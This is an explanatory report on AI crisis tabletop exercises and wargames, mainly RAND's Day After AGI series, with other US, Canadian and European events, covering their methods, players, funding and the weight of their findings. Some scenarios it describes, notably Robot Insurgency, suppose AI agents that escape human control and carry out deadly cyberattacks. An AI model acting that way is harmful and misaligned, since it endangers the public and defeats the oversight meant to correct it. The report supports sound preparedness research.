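# Government and Think-Tank Wargames of AGI Emergence and AI Crises

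## What are AI crisis exercises, and who runs them?

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, began inviting small groups of officials and analysts to play the Principals Committee, the meeting of cabinet-level security officials that advises the US President. A briefer described a fictional cyberattack that had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the scenario, intelligence agencies were reporting similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the President although nobody knew who was responsible.

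RAND ran this scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times. It is one of about a dozen publicly known exercises since 2024 in which government bodies and think tanks, most of them American, have put officials, executives and researchers through a simulated crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind RAND's series. They think US government policy on advanced AI will probably take shape through crises rather than mainly in advance, and that a government can prepare for a crisis it cannot predict.

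### Exercises, wargames and what they are for

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an invented crisis. RAND's format has 10 to 16 players, a facilitator who acts as National Security Advisor, and a prewritten script. In each round, or turn, the players receive new information and discuss it before deciding. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, they receive the same news in the second turn whatever they advised in the first.

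In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, often because an opponent reacts to them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one in July 2026, and its organisers, Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, describe it in CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Members of Congress played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, freight rail and login credentials, and the agent adapted its attacks to the Americans' defences.

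People in the field use "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. Jensen and Harding call their event both, and the news site Breaking Defense called a US Army tabletop exercise a wargame. The distinction is still useful because a tabletop exercise can show what players would want to do, but it doesn't include responses to their moves, so it gives little evidence on whether those moves would have worked. A wargame does include responses, though they are only as realistic as the designers' model of the opponent.

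After-action reports and playbooks come up often. An after-action report is the organisers' written account of what happened in an exercise and what they concluded. RAND's analysts compile theirs from notes on several runs of the same scenario, so their reports are interpretations rather than transcripts. A playbook is a plan written before a crisis that sets out who does what, in which order and with what authority.

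Organisers also have different aims. RAND mainly wants to discover problems, so its researchers listen for questions players could not answer, capabilities they wished the government had, and playbooks they thought should already exist. They kept the format to two hours with no preparation so they could repeat it with many kinds of audience. Other exercises train people. CSIS wanted to show lawmakers the trade-offs they would face in a fast-moving conflict, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Such an exercise can succeed without producing any written findings. The aims overlap, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page also presents the centre's games as preparation for policymakers.

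Testing an existing plan is harder, because someone must first have written one. The clearest public example comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. In the second of two exercises on AI security incidents, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). CISA published the finished version in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

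The U.S. Army's exercises don't fit this scheme well. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an event meant to speed up the adoption of AI in cyber defence. Technology executives took part, and the Army intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, so the exercise was partly a way to identify problems and partly a way to find products to buy.

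### AGI, frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the organisers do not share one definition. Smith and colleagues mention two approaches, one based on performing every human intellectual task at human level or better, the other on the ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, also written for RAND, requires only human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian report, requires human-level proficiency in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities and reserves the term artificial superintelligence for systems that far surpass people.

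A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, and this possibility is central to at least one scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise in which a US company tells the government that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and the players have no agreed standard for checking the claim.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Robot Insurgency includes such a scenario, as does the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), in which players receive ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat controllability and capability as separate variables, which lets them consider a superintelligence that obeys its owner perfectly.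 They consider this dangerous too, because the owner might use it to dominate everyone else.

In other exercises, people cause the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, used a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus made with AI. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had criminals exploit a commercial model for cyberattacks. A competing open-weight model then appears, which its developer cannot withdraw because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Neither scenario requires AGI, and the CISA, Army and CSIS scenarios don't either.

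### The main publicly known exercises

The table runs in order of the date of play, or of publication where the organisers' summary gives no date of play.

| Organiser | Sponsor or partners | Date | Players | Scenario | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, first AI exercise | US government, with industry partners | 13 June 2024 | More than 50 AI experts from government and industry | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | Press release and scenario (CISA) |
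| CISA, second AI exercise | US government, with industry partners | Between June 2024 and January 2025 | AI companies and critical infrastructure operators | No scenario on CISA's exercise page | Short description and the finished playbook (CISA) |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank | Co-host: Privy Council Office of Canada | 26 March 2025 | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Five possible states of AI by 2030, from a stall to uncontrollable superintelligence | Summary report (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) |
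| Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank | No sponsor named for the exercise | 8 April 2025 | Participants at a Johns Hopkins University symposium, playing US agencies and foreign states | Possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs that China may have AGI | Blog post (Institute for Security and Technology) |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | RAND income and philanthropic gifts | Four runs from spring 2025 | 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials | Deadly cyberattack of unknown origin, then uncontrolled AI agents | After-action report, October 2025 (Smith and colleagues) |
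| US Army, first AI exercise | Host: Secretary of the Army | September 2025 | About 15 chief executives | None given in the Army's account | A paragraph in a later news release (U.S. Army) |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | RAND income and philanthropic gifts | Six runs, published October 2025 | Groups advising the President | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have it | After-action report (Predd and colleagues) |
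| RAND, Viral Uplift | RAND income and philanthropic gifts | Ten runs, published April 2026 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | Pandemic from an AI-generated virus, then a race for similar weapons | After-action report (Shenk and colleagues) |
| US Army, AI TTX 2.0 | Design support: Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank | 27 April 2026 | 14 industry executives with Army and Pentagon leaders | Indo-Pacific crisis in which an enemy's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can respond | News release and press reports (U.S. Army) |
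| RAND Europe | UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute | Three sessions, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials per session in Germany, the Netherlands and France, acting as cabinet members | Criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears | Research report (Shamir and colleagues) |
| CSIS | General support to CSIS | 21 July 2026 | Members of two House committees against an AI agent | Chinese cyberattacks on US transport during a Taiwan crisis in 2027 | Organisers' article, webcast of opening remarks, press reports (CSIS) |

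The events in the table vary widely in scale and format. The Viral Uplift row covers ten sessions, while the Institute for Security and Technology's row covers one workshop on the sidelines of a conference. Participants in the Canadian event spent a day comparing possible futures rather than playing a crisis game. It is included because a central government office co-hosted it and the futures included loss of control.

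The players' column also needs careful reading, because when an organiser writes that "participants" wanted something, those participants may have been cabinet-level veterans or junior researchers. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only the last of the four groups consisted entirely of current or former officials.

RAND's funders for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing supporters of research on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but their funding may help explain why RAND has a separate scenario for loss of control, which hardly appears in the Army's or CISA's exercises.

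### Why the public record is partial

Most of these events took place in private. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) advertised a webcast of the introductory statements but said the game itself would be private. Defense One reported that organisers asked reporters to leave before play so that lawmakers could speak more candidly. Reporters based their description of the scenario on a summary they received just before the simulation began. Accounts of what happened after that come mostly from people with a stake in the event: Jensen and Harding, who designed it and want Congress to fund more such games, and the lawmakers, whose account appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). These accounts may be accurate, but nobody independent has published a check on them.

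Rules about naming speakers also limit what readers can learn. The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal the speaker's name or employer. RAND gives its players' professional backgrounds but not their names. At the Army's 2026 exercise, two companies asked to stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. Officials probably speak more freely on these terms, but a reader cannot tell whether a worry came from an intelligence officer or from a company with a commercial interest.

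Cybersecurity agencies also use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour markings that tells recipients how widely they may share information. CISA marked its playbook TLP:CLEAR, which permits publication. CISA's *Situation Manual* (2025), a template for the booklet that exercise players receive, is marked TLP:GREEN, which lets recipients share a document with peers in their own community but not through public channels. TLP:AMBER limits sharing to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. Outsiders may therefore find almost nothing to read about an exercise even when it is unclassified.

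CISA's first AI exercise lasted four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It brought together experts from government agencies and 15 companies, by the count in FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, and Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described withholding it as standard practice. The agency has since posted that scenario on its exercise page, but not the one from its second exercise.

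Even RAND, the most open organiser, publishes reports on only a small share of its exercises. RAND says its AGI centre has run "hundreds of immersive simulations", but its three after-action reports in the table cover 20 runs, at most a tenth of the total. More reports may follow, since Girven, a researcher on the series, has named a scenario called Cyber Surprise as a subject for a future one.

The table probably omits some kinds of exercise altogether, most obviously classified games. The Pentagon has run war games for decades, and some recent ones very likely involved advanced AI, but outsiders cannot count them. The classified games likely include some about using AI to attack, since Army officials told reporters that their 2026 exercise dealt with securing the Army's own networks and not with offensive use. The table also contains nothing organised by China or Russia, but this is weak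 evidence that their governments don't rehearse such crises.

Companies run exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, including a political backlash against themselves. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. These exercises matter because a developer would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong, and a government planning its own response would want to know the company's plans for the first hours.

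Tests of real plans are probably also under-represented. A think tank that finds the government unprepared for an invented crisis has good reason to publish, but an agency whose own shutdown procedure fails a test has good reason not to, because the report would reveal weaknesses to attackers.

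## How does RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise work?

RAND adapted the method of its AGI exercises from "The Day After", a format that earlier RAND researchers developed in their work on nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, according to Smith and colleagues. For a fuller account, they refer readers to chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, a 2003 RAND volume edited by Stuart Johnson, Martin Libicki and Gregory Treverton.

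### From nuclear crises to AGI

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the nuclear series, which RAND ran for the US Air Force. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Air Force wanted to know how the United States should respond as more countries became able to build nuclear weapons. RAND wrote four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one.

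Teams of six to 12 people advised a fictional President in three steps. They started on "the Day Of", when the nuclear situation changed critically, for example because a country threatened to use a weapon. They then moved to "the Day After", when someone had used one. Finally they went back months or years to "the Day Before" and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. After each step the team wrote the President a decision memo.

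Millot and colleagues considered several other methods, and their reasons for rejecting them explain much about the AGI exercises. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the team could not draw a random sample. The team also decided against a two-sided game, in which one group played the United States and another played a new nuclear power, partly because each game might take a different course, making the players' strategies hard to compare. Running such a game would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the players. The fixed script that RAND uses today also makes strategies easier to compare, because every group faces the same problem.

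In 1995 RAND applied the format to attacks on computer networks, which the Pentagon had only begun to think about. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of one scenario, a conflict with Iran, over five months, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries as players. Molander and colleagues thought the method suited a subject that was new and technically difficult for policymakers. AGI is also new and technically difficult for them, and most of the expertise on it is likewise in private companies.

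RAND's work on AGI began in December 2023 with the question of how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. Mitre and Predd take no position on when that might happen, but they treat AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility, because a government that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if such AI arrived.

RAND chose a crisis exercise because it expects US policy on AGI to take shape mainly through crises. Smith and colleagues expect this because uncertainty about what form AGI's effects will take makes it hard to write rules in advance.

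That expectation is a judgement that the exercises can't test. Every session starts after something has gone wrong, so players never see whether an earlier law would have prevented the crisis. But the case for planning doesn't depend on the expectation being entirely right, because even a government that legislated early and well would face some emergencies.

### One session, step by step

RAND runs the exercises through a programme called Infinite Potential. Each scenario must describe an acute crisis for US national or economic security that also marks a step towards a future transformed by AI.

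The organisers first give each player a role, such as Secretary of State. Smith and colleagues call this "light roleplay". Players represent the office's interests and responsibilities, but they do not have to stick to them or imitate anyone who has held the post. Some sessions have no roles, and players draw on their own experience.

An expert then briefs the group on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow from each option. The scenario gives the players courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs as a starting point. By the end of the turn, the players should have advice for the President.

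In the second turn, the expert returns with news. The crisis has usually become worse, though sometimes it has just gone in an unexpected direction. In Robot Insurgency, for example, a week has passed and the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack. Players discuss the new situation in the same way as before, and the facilitator then asks what they now think of their first decisions.

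Some sessions add backcasting, in which players ask what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or reduce the harm. This step was standard in the nuclear exercises, where it was called "the Day Before." In two Robot Insurgency sessions that included backcasting, players discussed how the government might require shutdown switches in networked machines and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Skipping backcasting saves time, but players who want a switch in the middle of an emergency have less reason to think about who else might use it.

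The scenario usually takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND chose a short interval because AI is improving quickly and it wanted to explore crises that could happen soon. The short interval also lets players assume that politics, alliances and technical weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. The interval can be shorter. Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, less than about a year after the first groups played it.

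The exercise lasts two hours and has ten to 16 participants, which leaves each person about seven to 12 minutes to speak, minus the time spent on briefings. A group can bring out first reactions, disagreements and questions that nobody in the room can answer in that time, but it can't work out a detailed plan.

### How notes become findings

The AGI exercises rely on a notetaker instead of the written memos that the nuclear teams left after each step. The notetaker records what players say and the needs they only imply. The analysts who watched the sessions then sort these notes into key issues, response capabilities and playbooks.

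A key issue is a judgement that the players' advice depends on. For example, if they would recommend one response to an attack by China and the opposite response to an attack by terrorists, the attacker's identity is a key issue. Each key issue also points to information that the government could start collecting now. A response capability is something the government must be able to do in the crisis, and the playbooks are plans for using these capabilities.

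In an invented example, the briefer tells the players that software hundreds of hospitals use to order medicines has started cancelling orders, and that an AI agent in the software is responsible. The player acting as health secretary asks which hospitals use it, and nobody knows. Another player wants to switch the software off, but a third points out that some hospitals may have forgotten how to order by hand. In the second turn, hospitals in Europe report the same problem, and the company that makes the software can't tell whether the cause is a fault or an intruder.

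An analyst reading the notes might record "fault or attack?" as a key issue and then list two capabilities: finding out quickly which hospitals run the software, and disconnecting it without cutting off supplies. The playbook would specify who gives the order to disconnect, who warns the hospitals and how they get medicines in the meantime.

No player in this example asked for a way to find the affected hospitals. The analyst inferred the need from an unanswered question. Another analyst might have concluded that Congress should require software companies to keep customer lists and hand them over in an emergency, which would be a law rather than a government capability. Both readings are reasonable, and the notes alone would not be enough to choose between them.

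Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point, which helps readers judge it, but their wording is not always consistent. In their key takeaways, they write that many participants thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems. In their detailed account, they attribute the point about communications to one run out of four. Both can be true, since a run has about a dozen players, but the key takeaways suggest wider agreement.

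### Scale, players and funding

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. These figures fit the format, working out to about 13 players per two-hour session and about six sessions per scenario. RAND's later figure of "hundreds", which also appears on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, has no breakdown by scenario.

To recruit officials for Robot Insurgency, the team began with people whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's AI experts. It also invited policymakers who had worked on AI and expressed an interest in it, even if their latest job was unrelated. The current officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and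 Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. The team chose analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks for their knowledge of AI and its security implications.

The four groups that resulted were quite different:

| Robot Insurgency run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
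|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The third group in particular was far from a real Principals Committee, with nine junior analysts and one person from government. Smith and colleagues count RAND's analysts together with those from other organisations, so readers can't tell how many players were colleagues of the people running the exercise. Millot and colleagues gave that figure for the nuclear exercises, in which RAND staff made up 39 of the 239 participants overall, but 27 of the 79 in the Korea series. They also named the participants and published a separate volume of materials so that others could run the exercises.

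Besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, RAND names DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures and Longview as having made or recommended gifts towards the Robot Insurgency work. RAND says donors do not influence its findings, but this assurance does not cover the choice of subject. Smith and colleagues say the research team itself chose to emphasise loss of control, because people often describe the potential harm as very large even though it is unclear how it might come about.

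The Air Force sponsored the nuclear series, and the 1995 exercises supported a board that the Secretary of Defense had set up. RAND started the AGI exercises on its own initiative, so it can choose scenarios that an agency might find embarrassing or far-fetched, but no government office has asked for the results or has to respond to them.

### How much weight the findings can bear

Four runs, or even the ten runs of Viral Uplift, are too few to show how officials in general would behave, and adding more wouldn't solve the problem because of how participants were recruited. The pool was built around AI policy work and personal recommendations, so it probably contains a larger share of people who take AGI seriously than the government as a whole does. The invitation may also influence participants, since someone who has agreed to join a "Day After AGI" exercise is likely to suspect AI when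 the briefer describes an unexplained attack, a hint that officials in a real crisis would not have.

RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency script and its courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. This is normal for the method, and Molander and colleagues used "evolving versions" in 1995. But the changes weaken comparisons between groups, which were one of the main reasons for using a fixed script. If a later group raises an issue that an earlier one missed, the difference may come from the players or from the changes to the script.

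The prepared courses of action create a similar problem. Players' interest in an option is weaker evidence when the designers supplied it than when the players thought of it themselves. Readers of an after-action report usually can't tell which happened, so it would help if RAND marked the ideas that came from its own scripts.

Smith and colleagues say that RAND's observers chose the key issues after reviewing the notes. They give no rule for deciding when a remark is important enough to include, and they do not report that a second analyst sorted the notes independently. Their reviewers were RAND colleagues. With two hours of conversation per run, the analysts had a lot of freedom in what to pick out, though this doesn't imply that they got it wrong.

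The lists of capabilities have another weakness, which more careful note-taking would not fix. Players can ask for anything because the exercise doesn't assign costs to their requests. A group that wants faster attribution of attacks, backup systems for power and water, and a private channel to Beijing does not have to say which it would give up. The resulting list is useful for finding gaps but much less useful for deciding what to fund.

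Girven answers doubts about the realism of such scenarios by saying that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". That is a fair reply to the complaint that a particular crisis is unlikely, since a fire drill is useful without an accurate forecast of where the fire will start. It is a weaker reply when the question is what to buy or build, because spending on one kind of emergency leaves less for others, and choosing sensibly between them requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

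Girven also claims, more ambitiously, that the sessions are building an empirical base on how people reason about AGI, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. The Robot Insurgency report does not support that claim, because it contains no measure of decision quality. The 1995 exercises suggest that such a measure would be hard to interpret. Molander and colleagues observed that players' views of the threat almost always shifted during play, apparently towards greater concern. Without a comparison group, an exercise can't show whether the players learned something true about the threat or were reacting to a vivid story.

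Millot and colleagues said their findings had no statistical relevance, but they believed they had identified the main schools of thought that would dominate debate in Washington in the near future. It seems reasonable to expect about the same of the AGI exercises. Even then, an idea that interests players may never become policy. Many players in the nuclear series were interested in "virtual abolition", under which the major powers would give up all but a handful of their nuclear weapons, but the United States never adopted it.

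### Comparing scenarios

RAND has long planned to look for patterns across its scenarios. Smith and colleagues want to find issues that players try to resolve in several crises, and capabilities and playbooks that would help in more than one. Those would be good early investments, since the government would not need to guess which crisis was coming. Girven promised such a synthesis "eventually".

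RAND published a partial comparison on 16 November 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines observations from 26 games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. This is the largest set of games in any of the RAND after-action reports discussed here, and it brings their combined total to 46. But both scenarios concern the economy, and RAND does not appear to have published a comparison that also covers the cyberattack, the pandemic and the race with China. Such a comparison would show whether the same needs arise in unrelated crises.

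RAND has also combined exercises with other evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review to identify what companies and civil society could do about AI risks. It recommends, for example, that insurers and large buyers of AI reward developers for safety. Using several sources makes the findings less dependent on what a few groups happened to say in two hours. It also makes the exercises' contribution harder to isolate, because the paper presents its main finding as the joint result of all three sources.

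Even a full comparison of the scenarios would need care, because the same organisation designs the exercises, asks the same three questions about issues, capabilities and playbooks, and decides what to take from the notes. Some results would therefore probably repeat whatever the players think. Smith and colleagues have proposed a more demanding test. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, some players might start with a capability that earlier groups wanted, such as rapid attribution, or with better-protected infrastructure. Others might be asked to criticise a finished playbook. If players who can identify the attacker still cannot agree on what to do, the government would learn this before paying for the capability.

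## What did players do when told that AGI was near?

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Six groups played the scenario and advised the President on how to respond.

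The groups noticed similar gaps in what the government could do. According to Girven, players across the six runs wanted credible technical verification, a way of working with AI companies that could grow with the technology, quick analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act much faster than usual. But players disagreed about China. Some wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while others would have given up part of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

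Predd and colleagues trace the disagreement to a few questions that the players could not settle during the exercise: whether the technical claims were true, whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, how much time was left, and whether AI itself was more dangerous than falling behind China. Their key takeaways do not say how many players held each view, so the exercise is better evidence of why informed people disagree than of what a real Principals Committee would choose.

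### The problems behind the scenarios

RAND's researchers had already set out their questions about AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Mitre said that AGI might suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", such as a way to break through an enemy's cyber defences in a single first strike. It might also change the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopted it. Non-experts might use it to learn how to make dangerous weapons, or it might become autonomous enough to count as an independent actor. Finally, the race to build it might bring countries closer to war.

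Two Moonshots is mostly about the wonder weapon, the balance of power and the race. Viral Uplift is about weapons in the hands of non-experts, and Robot Insurgency is about autonomous AI. Mitre's list doesn't include mass unemployment, although RAND has since run games about economic disruption.

### Whether to believe the claims

The Chinese plan implicitly made a technical claim, since its 12-month deadline made sense only if AGI was within reach. The US company made its claim openly, but it was also asking for help and had an obvious reason to make its achievement sound important. Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether both claims were true.

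In Girven's account of the scenario, China announces its programme, but in the after-action report the news comes from US intelligence. The difference would matter to a real President because a government may announce a programme to impress its rivals, which would make the announcement weak evidence that it expects to succeed. A secret decision is less likely to be for show, but the intelligence about it could be wrong or incomplete.

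Experts disagree about how close the scenario is to China's real policy. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* (January 2025) identified at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI. One is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which concentrates on basic research and training talent. The other is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI practically and that AGI is not their goal.

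Both can be right, because a state can fund institutes that pursue AGI without making AGI a national policy goal. Chan's view is also compatible with the scenario, because the players hear about a new decision. But it implies that such a decision would be a sharp change in policy, and that officials should scrutinise the intelligence before starting their own programme in response.

Checking the American claim would be easier in one respect, because the government could ask the company for access to the model, but officials would still need to decide what to test. According to the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) summary of a January 2026 meeting on AGI and global risk, participants thought that definitions based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long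 periods, or affect military outcomes. By that standard, the President would learn little from the company's "performance threshold" until someone had tested the model for these abilities.

The government might start a race over a product that was merely good if it believed a false claim about AGI, or lose the months in which it could still influence what happened if it dismissed a true one. This is a strong argument for having government experts who can test such claims before a crisis, whichever policy towards China one prefers.

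### Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

Players debated exactly how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first. According to Predd and colleagues, their answers affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. A player who expects the winner to dominate for decades will accept more risk of confrontation than one who expects the loser to catch up within months.

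Mitre's wonder weapon is the most dramatic reason to care about being first. Even a short lead could be decisive if the leader used it to disable the other side's defences. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues from the history of the internet, where being first allowed the United States to set governance rules that served its interests and spread values such as free expression. This kind of advantage depends on other countries adopting American technology.

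The best argument against a decisive military advantage is James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, an attacker would need an extremely complex plan to work the first time, without testing it under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect important systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon concludes that even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

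Fearon's argument seems persuasive on nuclear war, but it covers only part of what worried the players. A country could be safe from invasion and still lose markets, influence and conventional military strength. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still want the United States to reach AGI first, though with much less reason to risk a war over it. Fearon is more worried that AGI would let small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine social cohesion on a large scale. Reaching AGI first would not obviously protect a country from these dangers.

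At the hearing where Chan testified, Mahmood reported the general view that China's most capable AI was about seven months behind America's. A seven-month lead fades unless the leader uses it to gain something lasting, or AGI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen the gap. Theft could also shorten the lead. Mahmood accused Chinese companies and the Communist Party of an escalating campaign to steal American AI. If that is right, money spent on speed would partly benefit China unless American companies also improved their security.

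Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, even if they are wrong. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a government that feared one might attack first to prevent it. In Two Moonshots, American officials would therefore have to consider both what a US crash programme would achieve and how Beijing would interpret it.

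### How much time was left

The players' sense of urgency depended partly on what they meant by AGI. A player who pictured a system that could soon design its own successor might think the government had days or weeks to respond, while one who pictured software that can do most office work might expect companies and armies to take years to adopt it. Both could accept the company's claim and still disagree about whether the President had to act that night. Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

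Experts also disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which countries cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and make war by miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and governments under pressure cut corners on safety and security. He forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI could do most of the economically valuable tasks people do on computers, and that it would make it much easier to carry out cyberattacks and produce biological weapons.

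Kreps's argument depends on transparency, and there is very little in Two Moonshots. Washington learns about China's plan from its intelligence agencies and has no agreed way to check the US company's claim. A faster race might then only give officials less time to find out what was going on, so Brundage's warning fits the scenario better.

### The case for acceleration

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American AI work or countering China's. They believed that AGI was close, that whoever built it first would keep an important advantage, and that China was trying to build it. They also thought an authoritarian rival with AGI would be more dangerous than an American system that might go wrong.

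Someone can accept the strongest version of this argument and still think AI is dangerous. If China will continue whatever the United States does, American restraint affects only who finishes first. A comfortable lead might also help safety, since a developer that is well ahead has time to stop and test its system. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the related argument that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, because AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from some policies that favour American developers, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to reject it.

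Someone who reasons this way should reconsider on learning that China's programme exists mainly on paper, or that rivals can copy each advance within weeks. Evidence that the American company couldn't control its own system should be an even stronger reason to reconsider. A lead is useful for safety only if whoever holds it slows down at the dangerous point. The second turn of Two Moonshots shows why that might not happen, since the leading company wants government help to continue.

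### The case for an understanding with China

Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up absolute advantage over China for an "entente", or understanding, that would serve human security in the longer term. They reasoned that if developers could not control AGI, it would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, whoever built it. Racing would leave less time to find and fix problems, and China's leaders had their own reasons to avoid a disaster. They concluded that both sides should accept limits that neither would accept alone.

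This position doesn't depend on goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while aiming nuclear missiles at each other, because both wanted to avoid a war that would destroy them. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) likewise suggests that AGI could both increase the risk of conflict and give the two governments new reasons to cooperate.

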